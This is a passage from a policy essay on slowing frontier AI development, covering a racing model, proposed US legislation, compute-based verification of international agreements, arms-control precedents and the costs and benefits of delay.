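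These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose a value of κ that makes the companies spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore cannot show that the prize is what drives real companies. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the companies race as fast as Gan assumes.

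The model also assumes that safety research done during a delay reduces the risk. Gan sets the usefulness of this research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Someone who thinks alignment is almost impossible, or easy, can reject the table while accepting Gan's reasoning about competition.

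Surprisingly, if every company in the model published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late and keep some findings secret, and that foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### Proposed laws in the United States

Amodei's proposals for legislation have five parts, which Stanton and Parekh describe:

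- **Risk assessments:** a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Mandatory testing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until the waiting period had passed.
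- **Pacing:** a company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The power to block training is the most important of these, because a dangerous model could do harm before its developer sold it. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure when they use this power, so they cannot stop a company secretly or arbitrarily.

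Only "significantly greater capabilities" would trigger the waiting period, so a company could try to avoid it by making several small improvements. If a 10 per cent improvement triggered the wait, two improvements of 9 per cent would add up to nearly 19 per cent without triggering it. Lawmakers could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. They would also need a measure of capability that companies could not easily distort. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI has proposed for comparing models, is a candidate, but it misses improvements from reinforcement learning.

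Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the bipartisan Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 began with the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan, and the two negotiated a comprehensive frontier safety bill. A single national law is easier for companies to follow, but it could reduce protection overall if it replaced stricter state laws with weak rules.

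The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much more drastic. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill covers systems people already use. The sponsors could fix this by narrowing the definition, but if they narrowed it too much, companies could build something just outside it. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That raises the same difficulty, because companies already use AI for part of almost every step of their research.

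None of these proposals is law. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected progress to be slow. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan expects them to be far more active than the Republicans and thinks some Republicans may join them. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a strong law before 2029 would need either many Republican votes or the president's support.

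American law would bind all the leading American companies but would not directly bind their Chinese rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly pessimistic even about domestic rules, and more so about international ones. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as an airline's or a nuclear power station's.

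### An agreement that inspectors could check

Countries that do not trust each other need a way to detect cheating. Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, are essential to making them. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Under an agreement, governments could declare their chips, let inspectors visit data centres and limit the computing power used in any one training run. Technical devices could report where a chip is or restrict which other chips it can connect to.

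The ideas behind AI models, or algorithms, are much harder to monitor. A few researchers with ordinary computers can work on them in secret, though they still need chips for experiments. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders paused, a secret project that started with their algorithms and had a fraction *p* of their computing power would catch up in

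8 × log₂(1/*p*) months

A project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. If AI made algorithmic progress twice as fast, these times would halve. But a pause could slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. Governments could lower the permitted amount of computing power each year as algorithms improve, but the limits would eventually cover machines that universities and ordinary businesses use.

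Carlsmith concludes that a broad coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous development for a few years, but that a decades-long pause might be impossible. Reliably preventing secret algorithmic research would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

An agreement also needs a way to let development continue once it is safe enough. Inside one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that does not build AI, as aircraft makers do with the Federal Aviation Administration, but an international body would need staff from rival countries. American developers who had to explain their best model to Chinese inspectors would expect its secrets to reach Chinese projects, and Chinese developers would have the same fear about American inspectors. A complete halt would avoid this problem, but countries would be less likely to sign one, and it would allow little alignment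 research on advanced models.

### Two arms-control treaties

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them has carried out such a test since. They could check on each other from a distance, because a nuclear explosion in the open air leaves fallout that aircraft can sample.

Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests out. Both countries then carried out most of their nuclear tests underground. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

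The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans had a programme too. Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but without inspections the United States could not prove it convincingly.

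Outsiders can detect large training runs by the buildings and electricity they require, much as they can detect atmospheric nuclear tests. Algorithmic research is harder to detect because, like biological research, it needs little space and has many innocent uses. A treaty on computing power might therefore hold while competition moved to algorithms, as nuclear testing moved underground.

The test ban was also easier to keep because the signatories gave up so little. They could continue to develop new weapons, and stopping the fallout was popular. An AI agreement strict enough to slow progress by years would require each country to give up far more, so it would need better inspections than the test ban did.

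### Enforcing limits by threat

Mutually assured AI malfunction is meant to slow countries down through threats of sabotage, without an agreement. Carlsmith thinks it would be "dangerously unstable", but that threats might help support a treaty. Countries could build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them, so that a government would gain little by expelling the inspectors.

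This might make it easier for rivals to trust an agreement, but it would put valuable equipment at risk from mistakes. Inspections would be a much safer first response to suspicious activity, with attack as a last resort.

Threats can also arise without anyone planning them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals might take extreme action to stop American AI if they believed, even wrongly, that it would drastically shift the balance of power. They suggest that the United States could protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals. This gives a country a selfish reason for restraint even if it does not fear losing control of AI. Such restraint is hard to prove, because a promise about how a government will use a future weapon is even harder to verify than a promise not to build one.

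### The costs of delay, and the case for being able to slow down

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would die during the delay who might otherwise have lived. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, for people alive today, a delay of a few years might be worth it but a decade or more would not. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. By his rough calculation, even if safe superintelligence would end both risks at once, another year of delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

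In Gan's scenario, the first 12 months of delay reduce the risk by 28 points, far more than the calculation requires. But if the risk from AI started at only 1 per cent, a year's delay could hardly reduce it enough to meet the upper figure. Carlsmith criticises people who demand near-certainty of safety before development continues, because the benefit of waiting shrinks as the remaining risk falls.

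His greatest worry is that slowing AI could concentrate power. If rival countries cannot agree on a neutral body, the alternatives include merging AI development into one giant project or letting one country enforce the rules by military force. Whoever controlled the project or the enforcement could abuse that power. A treaty could reduce this danger by dividing authority between several bodies and expiring unless its members renewed it, but each protection would also make the treaty more likely to collapse.

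Slowing down could also help authoritarian states if democracies regulate themselves more strictly or if a pause gives authoritarian states time to catch up. Carlsmith takes this risk more seriously than many supporters of a slowdown. A democracy could reduce it by keeping its models secure and making its strictest limits depend on what inspectors find abroad.

He still wants governments to "build the brakes", meaning to develop the ability to slow AI before deciding whether to do so. They could then choose to slow it if the evidence of danger became much stronger. Political attitudes could change quickly as AI affected more people. Even a few extra years could be valuable for alignment research, particularly if AI systems did much of the work.

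Some of this preparation would be useful even if governments never ordered a slowdown. A register of advanced chips would help enforce export controls, and independent testers could find security flaws. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One way is through the spread of chips. Inspectors could watch 50 large data centres much more easily than 50,000 small ones, and they would struggle to trace chips that companies sold years before anyone kept records.
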